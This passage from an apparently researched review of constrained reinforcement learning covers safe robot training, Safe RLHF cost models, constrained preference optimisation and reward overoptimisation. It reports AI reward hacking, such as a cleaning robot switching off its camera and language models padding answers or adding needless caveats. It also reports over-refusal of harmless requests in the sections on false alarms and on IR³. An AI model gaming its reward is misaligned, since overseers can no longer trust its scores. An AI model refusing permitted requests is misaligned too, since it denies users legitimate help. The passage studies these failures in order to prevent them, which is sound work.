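On simulated table-top tasks with an obstacle near the target, the robot completed 53.25 percent of runs without touching the obstacle, compared with 45 percent for SafeVLA's method. When the obstacle was in a new place, the rates were 49.6 and 49.5 percent. The developers also tested both methods on physical robot arms, along with WoVR, which uses a world model but has no safety cost. Each method had ten attempts at each of five tasks.

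| Method | Completed, out of 50 | Completed without touching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| WoVR | 33 | 11 |
| SafeVLA | 20 | 18 |
| SafeDojo | 38 | 35 |

About nine in ten completed runs were collision-free with the two constrained methods, SafeDojo and SafeVLA, compared with a third for WoVR. SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA therefore comes mainly from being better at the tasks. The simulated results support this, since the two methods avoided contact about equally often. Averaged over the original layouts, SafeDojo avoided all contact in 73 percent of runs and SafeVLA in 71 percent. With the obstacle moved, the figures were 74 percent for SafeDojo and 76 percent for SafeVLA.

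The starting value of the multiplier λ strongly affected the results, because training lasted for only 20 to 100 policy updates and λ had little time to adjust. On one task, the collision-free success rate was 38 percent with a starting value of 0.1, 58 percent with 0.2 and 26 percent with 0.6. A designer limited to a short training run therefore still has to tune the starting weight, even though λ adapts.

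Predicted harm can also differ from real harm. The chosen policy had a predicted cost of 0.10, half the limit, but *SafeDojo* warns that this doesn't show the policy would meet a limit on actual costs after deployment. Errors in the world model accumulate over long runs, and the contact labels don't distinguish a light touch from a heavy blow.

### Separating safe regions from dangerous ones

The Lagrangian method applies the same weight, λ, to safety costs everywhere, whether a robot is crossing an empty room or squeezing past a glass cabinet. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) applies the weight only where danger is near.

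A network called a *safety critic* learns to estimate the worst safety margin the robot will meet from its current position if it acts as safely as it can. The margin is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it breaks a safety rule. For a courier robot approaching a crossing, the estimate is positive while there is still room to brake. It turns negative once a collision is unavoidable, which may be some time before the impact. An ordinary cost would stay at zero until the impact.

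The critic's estimate then decides how training updates the policy:

- If the estimate is above a small buffer, the update uses only the reward.
- If it is not, the update ignores the reward and pushes the policy towards movements with a better safety estimate.

A multiplier still adjusts the strength of the second kind of update to keep the average cost near a budget. The critic also learns from stored experience, so each rare accident can contribute to many updates. The finished policy runs without the critic.

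A camera image doesn't directly give a safety margin, so another AI model scores each frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. Tayal and Nambi combine the scores and calibrate them against one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened.

They compared the method with SafeVLA's in five simulated environments, including two of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues had used. A run counted as a success only if the agent reached the goal without any violation.

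| Environment | SafeVLA: cost | ShieldVLA: cost | SafeVLA: success | ShieldVLA: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car | 2.66 | 1.30 | 22% | 32% |
| Small wheeled robot | 14.6 | 6.90 | 34% | 54% |
| Home robot, finding | 1.82 | 1.44 | 59% | 68% |
| Home robot, fetching | 8.98 | 5.50 | 34% | 49% |
| Robot arm | 13.4 | 3.50 | 34% | 45% |

Tayal and Nambi put the average reduction in cumulative cost at 57 percent. The table's figures give 47 percent if each environment counts equally, or 55 percent if the costs are added up first. Either way the reduction is substantial, although it was only 21 percent on the home robot's finding task.

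In a further test on the small wheeled robot, Tayal and Nambi kept the safety critic but applied its estimates everywhere as an ordinary penalty with a multiplier. The safety cost was 7.8, close to ShieldVLA's 6.9 and far below SafeVLA's 14.6, but the success rate was only 33 percent. So most of the reduction in cost seems to come from the critic's better warning signal, and most of the improvement in success from leaving the reward unchanged in safe places.

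That second feature is also risky because the policy maximises reward without penalty wherever the critic wrongly classifies a position as safe. The multiplier can't correct this, because it affects only the updates that the critic has already flagged. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that the method needs plenty of experience close to danger, which is hard to get when accidents are very rare. They have not yet tested it on physical robots.

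### Success that conceals harm

Most tests of these models measure only whether the robot completed its task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) re-scored runs from two widely used sets of simulated tasks, one on table tops and one in kitchens, without changing the tasks or retraining the models. It checked each run for eight kinds of violation, such as making contact with a force above 200 newtons, moving a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres, or tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees. A rule doesn't apply where the task requires breaking it, so a robot may tilt a bottle to slide it into a wine rack.

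Fifteen of the table-top models succeeded in more than 90 percent of runs, yet 18 to 28 percent of their runs were unsafe. In the kitchens, 38 to 56 percent of each model's successful runs broke at least one rule. Fan and colleagues tested five kitchen models on identical starting conditions and found that the more successful models were no safer. Success ranged from 43 to 82 percent, while the share of safe runs stayed between 49 and 52 percent.

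The exact rates depend on the thresholds, and some tasks may be difficult to complete within them. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every model broke a rule. It isn't clear whether the models or the rule is at fault. Fan and colleagues did not test SafeVLA, so their results show how much harm remains after ordinary training but provide little evidence of whether a limit would remove much of it.

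They did show that separate safety labels can help without a limit. They made 607 pairs of runs from the same starting position, one safe and one unsafe, and trained a model to prefer the safe one. Both runs in each pair had succeeded, so the model could not have learned the difference from a success score alone. After training, its share of safe runs rose from 85 to 91 percent on average, while its success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 percent.

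### What to report about a trained agent

A designer should report the return, the cost, and the share of episodes that succeed without any violation, because either the return or the cost alone can be misleading. In the simulated tests in *SafeDojo*, a filter that blocks risky movements avoided contact in 82 percent of runs, more often than SafeDojo itself, but only 28.5 percent of the filter's runs were both safe and successful. Comparing the agent's return with that of an unconstrained agent shows how much the constraint reduces performance.

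The designer should measure the final cost on new episodes, run after training has stopped. Costs can oscillate during training, so a designer who keeps whichever version happened to look safest will tend to underestimate its cost unless it is tested again. The designer should report the limit, the cost for each type of harm, the worst episodes as well as the average, and the results of every training run instead of only the best one.

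The cost over the whole of training matters most when the agent learns on real equipment or around people, where early mistakes do real damage. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring it with the cost rate, but concede that this can't distinguish a steady run from an unstable one. In episodes of 1,000 steps, an agent whose cost is 25 in every episode has a cost rate of 0.025, and so does one whose cost alternates between 0 and 50. Also reporting the highest cost of any batch would distinguish them. For an agent trained entirely in simulation, the cost rate is mainly useful as a sign of how stable training was.

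Finally, the designer should test the agent in unfamiliar settings and hold it to the same limit. Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting and materials in their simulated homes, separately and together. On the finding task, the robot's violations rose from 1.9 per episode to between 2.5 and 3.2, exceeding its training limit of 2.3 under every change, although the team concluded that its safety largely held up. In similar tests by Tayal and Nambi, ShieldVLA's cost on that task fell slightly, but its cost on the small wheeled robot rose from 6.9 to 10.7 when colour and lighting changed together.

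Tasks that the agent can't complete are worth including too. When Zhang and colleagues gave their robots unfamiliar goals and instructions that made success almost impossible, the robot trained on reward alone had 72 violations per episode, many of them repeated collisions. The robot trained with a limit had 2.2 and often stopped moving after searching for a while.

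## Learning the cost from human judgements

Software could count the costs for the simulated robots described so far, such as 1 for every collision. The harm in a language model's output depends on what the text means, which no simple program can measure. A list of forbidden words, for example, would flag a warning about poison but miss politely worded instructions for using it. Designers instead ask people to judge sample responses, then train a network, the *cost model*, to predict those judgements.

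Researchers were already learning rewards in this way. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A *reward model* R learns to score responses, on the assumption that

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two responses have equal scores, there is a 50 percent chance that people prefer the first, and if the first scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88 percent. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that score highly.

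### Asking two questions instead of one

A single choice between two responses combines judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to make methamphetamine. A detailed, accurate answer is the most helpful response and also the most harmful. An annotator who can pick only one response must weigh harm against helpfulness. In effect, each annotator applies a fixed but unstated penalty for harm, and the penalty may differ between annotators.

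*BeaverTails* is a dataset that keeps the two judgements apart. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, a companion project, used the same scheme to train a language model with a cost limit. Annotators work in two stages:

1. They read the prompt and response together and check them against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation, financial crime and self-harm. The response gets a "safe" label only if it poses no risk in any category.
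2. They rank several responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness ranking ignores harm.

Judging the prompt and response together matters because a good answer can make the exchange harmless even when the question is bad. For example, one test prompt asks how to "get rid of" homeless people, and a response about affordable housing is harmless.

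Annotators found it hard to separate the two qualities at first, so the researchers wrote guides with examples. They also tested about 200 candidates and kept 70. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that these annotators had similar cultural backgrounds and that some harm categories, such as child abuse, had few examples. One of the categories is "controversial topics, politics", so a cost model trained on these labels may score some political discussion as harmful.

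### Giving the cost a zero point

The reward model needs only the helpfulness rankings. For each pair of responses, training reduces the loss

reward loss = −log σ(R(more helpful) − R(less helpful))

which is small when the more helpful response has a much higher score. The same formula would teach a cost model C to rank responses by harm, but it wouldn't say where harm begins. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the differences unchanged, so a limit of zero would have no meaning.

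Dai and colleagues therefore add two terms that use the safety labels. If A is the more harmful response of a pair,

cost loss = −log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s_A·C(A)) − log σ(s_B·C(B))

where s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The added terms penalise unsafe responses with negative scores and safe responses with positive ones. They have the same effect as comparing each response with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the boundary and scores zero.

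Suppose annotators label A unsafe and B safe. These are the losses for three invented sets of scores:

| C(A) | C(B) | Ranking term | Label term for A | Label term for B | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.127 | 1.313 | 1.753 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.313 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 1.261 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.049 | 0.127 | 0.313 | 0.489 |

In the first row, the ranking is right, but B is safe and should not have a positive score. Lowering both scores by 1.5 doesn't affect the ranking term, but it makes B's score negative and reduces the total loss. Moving the scores further apart reduces the loss again.

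### From every response to the average

Dai and colleagues wanted the highest average reward with C ≤ 0 for every response to every prompt, but they limited only the average cost. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. The lower limit leaves a margin because it requires the average response to be clearly safe. Rectified Policy Optimization and HC-RLHF, described earlier, were later attempts to improve on this limit.

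Training uses the Lagrangian method and adjusts λ using a moving average of the cost. A further penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its starting version.

### The experiment of 2023

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave both safe and harmful responses, often to the same prompt. They trained it in three rounds. In each round, they collected new responses and judgements, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the current model with prompts designed to draw out harmful responses (*red-teaming*) and added the successful prompts to the data.

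According to the annotators, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent. People and GPT-4 also compared the models' responses in pairs, and the researchers used these comparisons to calculate Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness with human judges, and 245 and 268 with GPT-4. A lead of 238 points corresponds to winning about 80 percent of comparisons.

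The model therefore improved on both measures, at least on the team's own test prompts. The annotators applied the same 14 categories in training and testing, so the 2.45 percent doesn't show how the model handles harms outside them. The first cost model put 96 percent of test responses on the correct side of zero, but the next two put only about 85 percent there, probably because the red-team prompts were harder to judge.

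### Separate labels or an adaptive multiplier?

Safe RLHF differs from ordinary RLHF in its labels and in its multiplier, and the comparisons only partly separate their effects. Ji and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare several trained models with the original Alpaca-7B:

| Training | More helpful than Alpaca-7B | More harmless than Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| One mixed label, no multiplier | 65.07% | 68.64% |
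| Multiplier, with the highest of 14 harm classifiers as the cost | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Multiplier, with the average of the 14 classifiers as the cost | 69.43% | 59.07% |

The mixed-label model lacked both the separate labels and the multiplier, so its lower scores reflect both changes. The models with classifiers had a multiplier but no harm rankings, and they were the most harmful. An adaptive multiplier therefore doesn't make up for a poor cost function. A yes-or-no classifier is little help in telling which of two unsafe responses is worse, and a response that falls into several categories isn't necessarily more harmful than one in a single category.

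Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by keeping the separate reward and cost models but fixing the weight on the cost. They tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100. The smallest two and the largest three improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF. This advantage comes from the adaptive multiplier, although a finer search between 1 and 5 might have reduced it.

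The direct evidence for separate labels is that annotators agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69.0 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5 percent of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7 percent when they gave one overall preference. With the overall preference, their agreement with the researchers also fell from at least 90 percent to below 80. However, in the larger release of *BeaverTails*, agreement was 62.4 percent for helpfulness rankings and 60.9 percent for harmlessness rankings, about the same as for the overall preference. Agreement on the yes-or-no safety label was higher, at 81.7 percent. The more dependable benefit of separate labels is that they give the designer a cost to limit, which an overall preference can't provide.

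### Direct-preference methods

Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and a reinforcement-learning run, which is expensive and can be unstable. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) avoids reinforcement learning by training the language model on the comparisons themselves. It relies on a mathematical result about the best policy π for a reward r when training penalises drift from a reference model π_ref with strength β:

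r(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt x

The last term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the language model's own probabilities can replace the reward scores in the comparison formula, and no separate reward model is needed.

A cost limit is difficult to apply because people compare responses for helpfulness and for harm, but not for the combined score, r − λc. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) solved this by scoring the responses with trained reward and cost models and relabelling each pair by r − λc. They then ran DPO on the new labels, measured the average cost, adjusted λ and repeated these steps.

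With a cost limit of zero, their best model had an average reward of 4.26 and an average cost of −0.58. The first-round Safe RLHF model had a reward of only 0.39 and a cost of −11.64, far below the limit. The two started from different base models, so the method alone doesn't explain the gap. The costs of their best model also had a spread of 16.7 around the average. If they were roughly normally distributed, almost half its responses would have been unsafe.

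Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, do without the reward and cost models. They first train one language model with DPO on the helpfulness comparisons, so that its probabilities encode the reward. They then train a second one on the harm comparisons, using a rearranged formula for the difference in cost between responses A and B:

c(A) − c(B) = (1/λ) × [difference in reward − difference in combined score]

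The first model gives the difference in reward, and the second model's probabilities give the difference in combined score. Suppose λ is 2, and A scores 3 points higher than B on reward but only 1 point higher on the combined score. The formula then implies that A's cost is 1 point higher than B's, and that people would call A more harmful 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the second model until such predictions match the annotators' judgements.

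This method needs two trained models instead of three and fits on a single processor. On the Safe RLHF test prompts it did worse than the third-round Safe RLHF model, but it did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods. Du and colleagues also prove that reward and cost approach their ideal values as the data and the number of rounds grow. The proof covers a version that uses fresh human safety judgements in every round, which is expensive. The versions they tested either fixed λ at a value between 1 and 4 or adjusted it with the cost model from Safe RLHF.

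SafeDPO (2025) is simpler still and trains only one model. If the more helpful response in a pair is unsafe and the other is safe, it swaps their order so that the safe one is preferred, then runs DPO. In tests by Du and colleagues, it did clearly worse than their method.

### A fixed penalty that stops at the limit

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues against adaptive multipliers. The usual theory guarantees only that the limit holds on average over the policies produced during training, and a designer can't average the parameters of large networks to get one policy that meets it. The courier that alternated between careful and reckless driving had the same problem.

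The alternative is a fixed weight w on the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit:

maximise J(π) − w·max(C(π) − d, 0)

This works better than an ordinary fixed penalty. In the earlier example, an ordinary penalty of 2 made the courier drive carefully in every round, for a reward of 10. The new formula penalises only violations beyond an average of one per round, so the courier drives recklessly in a quarter of its rounds and gets a reward of 11.5, exactly as it would with a limit. Any weight above the break-even value of 1.5 has this effect, so the designer doesn't need to know that value exactly. Like any fixed penalty, however, it fails if the pay rises far enough.

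A theorem in the paper requires the weight w to be at least R_max/ε to keep the excess cost below ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. With rewards from 0 to 10 and an allowed excess of 0.05, w would have to be at least 200. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative. If they can be as low as −R_max, the weight has to be twice as large. The experiments instead use a moderate weight chosen by trial and error. Despite the method's name, the theorem limits only the average cost, not the cost of each individual response.

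The method has a new cost model too. It is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, without rankings. The data include attempts to trick the model (*jailbreaks*) and harmless answers that contain alarming words. To separate the effects of the two changes, the researchers trained four models and asked people to judge their responses:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
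|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed weight above the limit | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed weight above the limit | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new cost model helped more than the new objective, and combining them helped much more than the sum of their separate effects. The test prompts came from the same collection as the classifier's training data, which probably favoured the classifier. In a larger human comparison on 1,172 prompts, the full method was more harmless than Safe RLHF in 677 cases and less harmless in 455. Its lead over SACPO, the two-step direct-preference method described earlier, was only 554 to 509.

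The classifier's success seems to contradict the 2023 finding that rankings are better than classifiers. The two tests used different data and different kinds of classifier, so the quality of the labels may matter more than whether they include rankings.

### Applying the multiplier when the model answers

The methods above change the language model's weights, so a designer who wants a stricter limit has to train it again. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the model as it is and apply the multiplier when it answers. Their method, published in July 2026, first finds a suitable λ:

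1. Take a small set of prompts, sample several responses to each, and score them with a reward model and a cost model.
2. For a trial value of λ, give each response a weight that grows exponentially with its reward minus λ times its cost, and calculate the weighted average cost.
3. Use a binary search to find the λ at which this average meets the limit, which works because a higher λ never raises the average.

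The model writes N responses to each user prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc, a procedure called *best-of-N*.

In tests on two models with 3 billion parameters, the average cost exceeded the limit when λ was below the calculated value. When λ was above that value, the responses met the limit but lost more helpfulness than necessary. Of the methods that left the weights unchanged, best-of-N gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, but Safe RLHF had the best balance of all. The scoring models came from the Safe RLHF project and may have favoured it, although GPT-4o-mini also ranked it first.

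Chittepu and colleagues also tried using λ to steer each word choice as the model writes. The calculation is then only a rule of thumb, because the scores apply to complete responses. The scoring models gave these versions lower helpfulness scores than the untreated model.

Once λ is set, it works as a fixed penalty on each response's cost. With the value of 0.6 found for one model, an unsafe response with a reward of 5 and a cost of 3 scores 3.2, which is higher than the 2.6 for a safe response with a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. The limit also holds only if users' prompts resemble the ones used to find λ. Writing N responses to every prompt takes N times as much computing as writing one.

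In the same study, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate scoring models. GPT-4o-mini seems to have judged overall quality, much as a person giving a single mixed label might. Studies that rely on such a judge may therefore understate the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

### False alarms and unnecessary refusals

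A refusal is nearly always safe, so a language model can meet almost any cost limit by refusing more often. It may then refuse harmless requests, which is known as *over-refusal*. A cost model that mistakes harmless text for harmful text makes this worse.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* contains evidence of such mistakes. In one example, a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, and the response suggested calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model rated that response unsafe. On 1,000 labelled responses, this cost model flagged all 534 unsafe ones, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. The paper's new classifier, retrained on the same data as the Safe RLHF cost model, flagged 22 safe responses and missed 8 unsafe ones.

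The paper attributes the problem to the ranking part of the cost loss. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels. In a worked example, a safe response that annotators rank as more harmful than an even safer one gets a cost of about +0.1, which counts as unsafe. But the example assumes twice as many comparisons as labels, whereas the loss published by Dai and colleagues includes the safety labels of both responses in every comparison. With equal numbers of comparisons and labels, I calculate that the same response would have a cost of −0.45, which counts as safe.

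The false alarms may therefore have another cause, such as a cut-off in the wrong place. That would produce this pattern, in which the model catches every unsafe response and flags almost everything else. Dai and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 86 percent for their combined cost model, compared with 58 percent in the newer test.

A cost model's false alarms don't always lead the language model to refuse harmless prompts. The XSTest benchmark includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Human judges found that the Safe RLHF language model responded appropriately to 221 of them, almost as many as its rival's 225, but the Safe RLHF cost model rated only 18 of those responses as safe. A language model gains little by refusing if the cost model flags nearly everything, including refusals.

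Too high a penalty also makes responses less useful. With a fixed weight of 30, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* kept every test response in the safe region, even for jailbreaks, but many responses became much less helpful. Dai and colleagues argue that an adaptive multiplier avoids this because it falls once the limit is met. In their third round, the model was already safe enough and training mainly improved its helpfulness. This works only if the cost model is right about which responses are safe, so a designer should test both the cost model and the finished language model on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

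### Lost capability

Safety training can also weaken skills that have nothing to do with harm, a loss often called the *alignment tax*. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, measured it on newer models that had already had safety training. These are some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Training | Successful attacks (HarmBench) | Mathematics (MATH) | Following instructions (AlpacaEval) |
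|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.83% | 74.80% | 94.35% |
| Safe RLHF | 32.25% | 44.63% | 57.02% |
| PeCAN | 18.48% | 75.20% | 94.35% |
| NSPO | 0.50% | 75.05% | 94.33% |

Safe RLHF damaged the model's skills and also made it less safe on this test, possibly because the helpfulness rankings ignore harm and so reward good answers to dangerous questions. When Niu and colleagues trained another model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, on those rankings alone, the share of successful attacks rose from 7.5 to 57.3 percent. When the labels are separated in this way, only the cost discourages harm.

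The loss of skill may have less to do with the cost limit than with the training data. The original Safe RLHF training also trains on the examples used to build Alpaca-7B, which may pull a stronger model back towards an older model's style. PeCAN, a direct-preference method that calculates λ before training the language model, preserved both skills, though it didn't make the model safer either.

NSPO, the method that Niu and colleagues propose, restricts how safety training may change the model. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W. The researchers run 1,000 ordinary examples of common sense, mathematics and code through the model and record the inputs K that each layer receives. Safety training may then make only changes Δ for which ΔK = 0, so that

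(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

and the layer's output on those examples stays the same. In practice the changes only have to be close to this ideal, because exact zeros are rare.

NSPO trains the model only for safety, as judged by a separate classifier, with no helpfulness reward or cost limit. It protects the model's other abilities by restricting how training can change it. This reverses the roles in Safe RLHF, where helpfulness is the goal and safety the constraint. Increasing the number of ordinary examples from 500 to 2,000 allowed fewer changes, so the model kept more of its skills but was less safe. The tests didn't include harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so the preserved scores don't rule out over-refusal.

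## Using limits against reward hacking itself

Even with a perfect cost model, an agent can still game its reward, as the cleaning robot does when it switches off its camera. But mathematically, a constraint can apply to any measurable quantity, so a designer can instead limit the reward score or a measure of how much of that score comes from hacking.

A designer sets a limit on harm by deciding how much harm is acceptable, but has to find a limit on reward by experiment, because a higher score is good only up to some unknown point. The score also doesn't show how the agent earned it. In the earlier example, careful cleaning earned 80 points in a shift of 100 steps. With the reward capped at 80, a robot that cleans nothing can still reach the cap by keeping its camera off for about 78 steps.

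### When a higher score means lower quality

Language models trained on a learned reward often improve at first, then get worse while their reward score keeps rising. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calls this *overoptimisation*. Because human ratings are expensive, researchers usually study it using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They train smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, then train a language model on a proxy and track its gold score.

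Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tried to stop training at the *proxy point*, the score beyond which a higher score means lower quality. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using two rewards. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches what the person really said next, and the intent score measures whether the line is the same type, such as a question or a piece of information.

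They located the proxy points in three steps:

1. They trained models on one reward at a time, with nothing to keep them close to the original model. Quality rose and then fell in both cases.
2. They plotted quality against both rewards and fitted a smooth surface to the results, leaving out regions with little data.
3. They took the highest point of the surface, which was a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48.

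The two rewards are correlated, so the best stopping point for one depends on the other. Estimating each reward's proxy point separately gave worse results.

### Holding the score in place

Moskovitz and colleagues tried three ways of using these points as limits:

| Method | Objective | Requirement for each score |
|---|---|---|
| All-PPO | Maximise the weighted sum of the scores | At or below its proxy point |
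| µ-PPO | Stay close to the original model | At or above its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the original model | Exactly at its proxy point |

All-PPO is the nearest equivalent of a cost limit. The other two methods treat the rewards as requirements and minimise the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the model's word probabilities have moved from their starting values. This partly addresses the problem of the robot that reaches its cap without cleaning, because many policies can earn the same score and these methods search for the one that has changed least.

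ξ-PPO raises the weight on a score when the score is too low and lowers it when the score is too high. Unlike a cost multiplier, this weight can become negative, so training can push a score back down. If the intent score reaches 0.51, for example, its weight falls and training pushes the score back towards 0.48.

Over five runs of each method, ξ-PPO and µ-PPO produced better conversation than ordinary training with fixed weights. ξ-PPO did slightly better than µ-PPO, possibly because µ-PPO let the intent score drift above its proxy point. All-PPO kept the scores below their limits but did less well. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, and in one All-PPO run the weights and scores swung widely. The comparison with ordinary training was reasonably fair, since its fixed weights were the best from ten trial runs, the same number the team used to find the proxy points.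 ξ-PPO also did better than ordinary training when training ran three times as long, because the fixed weights suited only the original training length.

Quality depended on where the limits were set. With both thresholds 10 percent lower, quality improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. With both 10 percent higher, the model kept raising the scores past the point where they were useful, and quality was again worse. An error in either direction therefore lowers the quality that the limits were meant to protect, whereas a harm limit that is 10 percent too strict usually just reduces reward.

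### The need for a trusted evaluation

A developer can't find a reward's proxy point from the reward alone, because the reward keeps rising after quality has started to fall. All these methods therefore need some access to a better judge. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest pausing training occasionally to ask human raters to judge quality, if the developer can afford it.

They also reduced the number of training runs needed by using a search that starts with a few pairs of thresholds, trains the model towards each, measures its quality and moves towards the better pairs. The search gave good results in a single run of twice the usual length, but the range of workable thresholds was small, so it had a fair chance of starting near a good answer.

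They scored models by the average of six automatic measures of wording and variety, which they chose because overoptimisation occurs against them, not to model human preferences. They used the same average to locate the proxy points and to grade the finished models. The experiment therefore shows that constraints can hold training near a known turning point, but not that people would prefer the resulting conversation.

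A later comparison was less favourable to constrained RLHF. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Alpaca-7B on proxy reward models of three sizes and used a larger gold model to evaluate the results. Constrained RLHF held the proxy score near its threshold, but the gold score kept changing. They conclude that the proxy score alone may not show when overoptimisation begins. The multiplier also made training unstable.

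BSPO checks whether text resembles the reward model's training data. When responses contained only word choices that were plausible given that data, the reward model agreed with the gold model in 76 percent of comparisons. For other responses, agreement fell to 58 percent, not much better than guessing. BSPO gives unfamiliar word choices the lowest possible value and leaves the values of the others unchanged. It achieved the highest gold scores of the methods tested in the paper that introduced it, but it assumes that the reward model is right about familiar text.

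### Splitting the reward into clean and hacking parts

A limit on the whole score treats earned and unearned points alike. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to separate them and limit only the unearned part. They start from a language model that has already learned to hack its reward, and they don't need the original reward model:

1. **Reconstruct the reward.** For each prompt, they collect one response from the trained model and four from the model before training. A new network learns to give the trained model's response the highest score, which shows what training encouraged.
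2. **Break the score into features.** A *sparse autoencoder* describes the network's internal activity using a few active features at a time. Each feature adds to or subtracts from the score.
3. **Flag the suspicious features.** Using known examples of hacking, they flag each feature that raises the score and whose average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal.

The flagged features make up the hacking reward, R_hack, and the others make up the clean reward, R_clean. In a test on needlessly long responses, the method flagged 22 features, including ones for repetition, padding and unnecessary caveats.

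The constrained variant then solves

maximise E[R_clean] subject to E[R_hack] ≤ ε

where ε is typically 10 to 20 percent of the trained model's original average. A multiplier enforces the limit in the usual way. Beigi and colleagues compare this with optimising the clean reward alone, and with subtracting a fixed multiple of the hacking reward.

To see how the variants differ, suppose a concise response has a clean reward of 5 and a hacking reward of 0, while a padded one has a clean reward of 5.5 and a hacking reward of 3. The padded response might have the higher clean reward because the autoencoder missed one feature of padding.

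| Training objective | Concise | Padded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 5 | 8.5 | Always padded |
| Clean reward only | 5 | 5.5 | Always padded |
| Clean reward minus the hacking reward | 5 | 2.5 | Always concise |
| Clean reward, with average hacking at most 0.6 | 5 | 5.5 | Padded in one response out of five |

Ignoring the hacking reward removes the main incentive to pad responses but doesn't discourage padding. The penalty works here, though any multiple below about 0.17 would be too small. The cap needs no such multiple, but it still allows some fully padded responses because it limits only an average.

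### How the three variants performed

Beigi and colleagues tested all the variants on three kinds of hacking. In a simulated case, they compared the proxy reward with a known true reward. For needless length, they measured how often the model beat an alternative of equal length. For excessive caution, they measured how often it refused harmless requests. They also included *distillation*, which fine-tunes the model on its own responses that have a high clean reward and little hacking.

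| Training | True reward | Proxy minus true | Wins at equal length | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Proxy reward, staying close to the original model | 3.78 | 1.42 | 54.8% | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Clean reward only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 63.5% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Fixed penalty on hacking | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
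| Cap on hacking | 4.35 | 0.45 | 68.5% | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Distillation | 4.12 | 0.71 | 71.8% | 11.5% | 90.2% |

The proxy score is the sum of the second and third columns. With the cap, it fell from 5.38 to 4.80 while the true reward rose by 0.83, so the lost points had not reflected real quality. Most of that gain came from removing the hacking features from the reward, since the clean-reward variant alone raised the true reward by 0.69.

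The cap and the penalty performed almost equally well. Beigi and colleagues rank distillation last overall, although it had the highest win rate at equal length and needed much less computation.

Unlike the other two training objectives, the cap depends on an arbitrary constant in the reward. The reconstruction compares responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score doesn't affect it. The published formula puts that constant in the hacking part. If the constant is −2 in the padding example, the original average falls from 3 to 1, and a cap at 20 percent of that average allows padding in 73 percent of responses. If it is +2, even a model that never pads exceeds the cap. A designer should therefore leave the constant out and cap only the contributions of the flagged features.

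### Trusting uncertain rewards less

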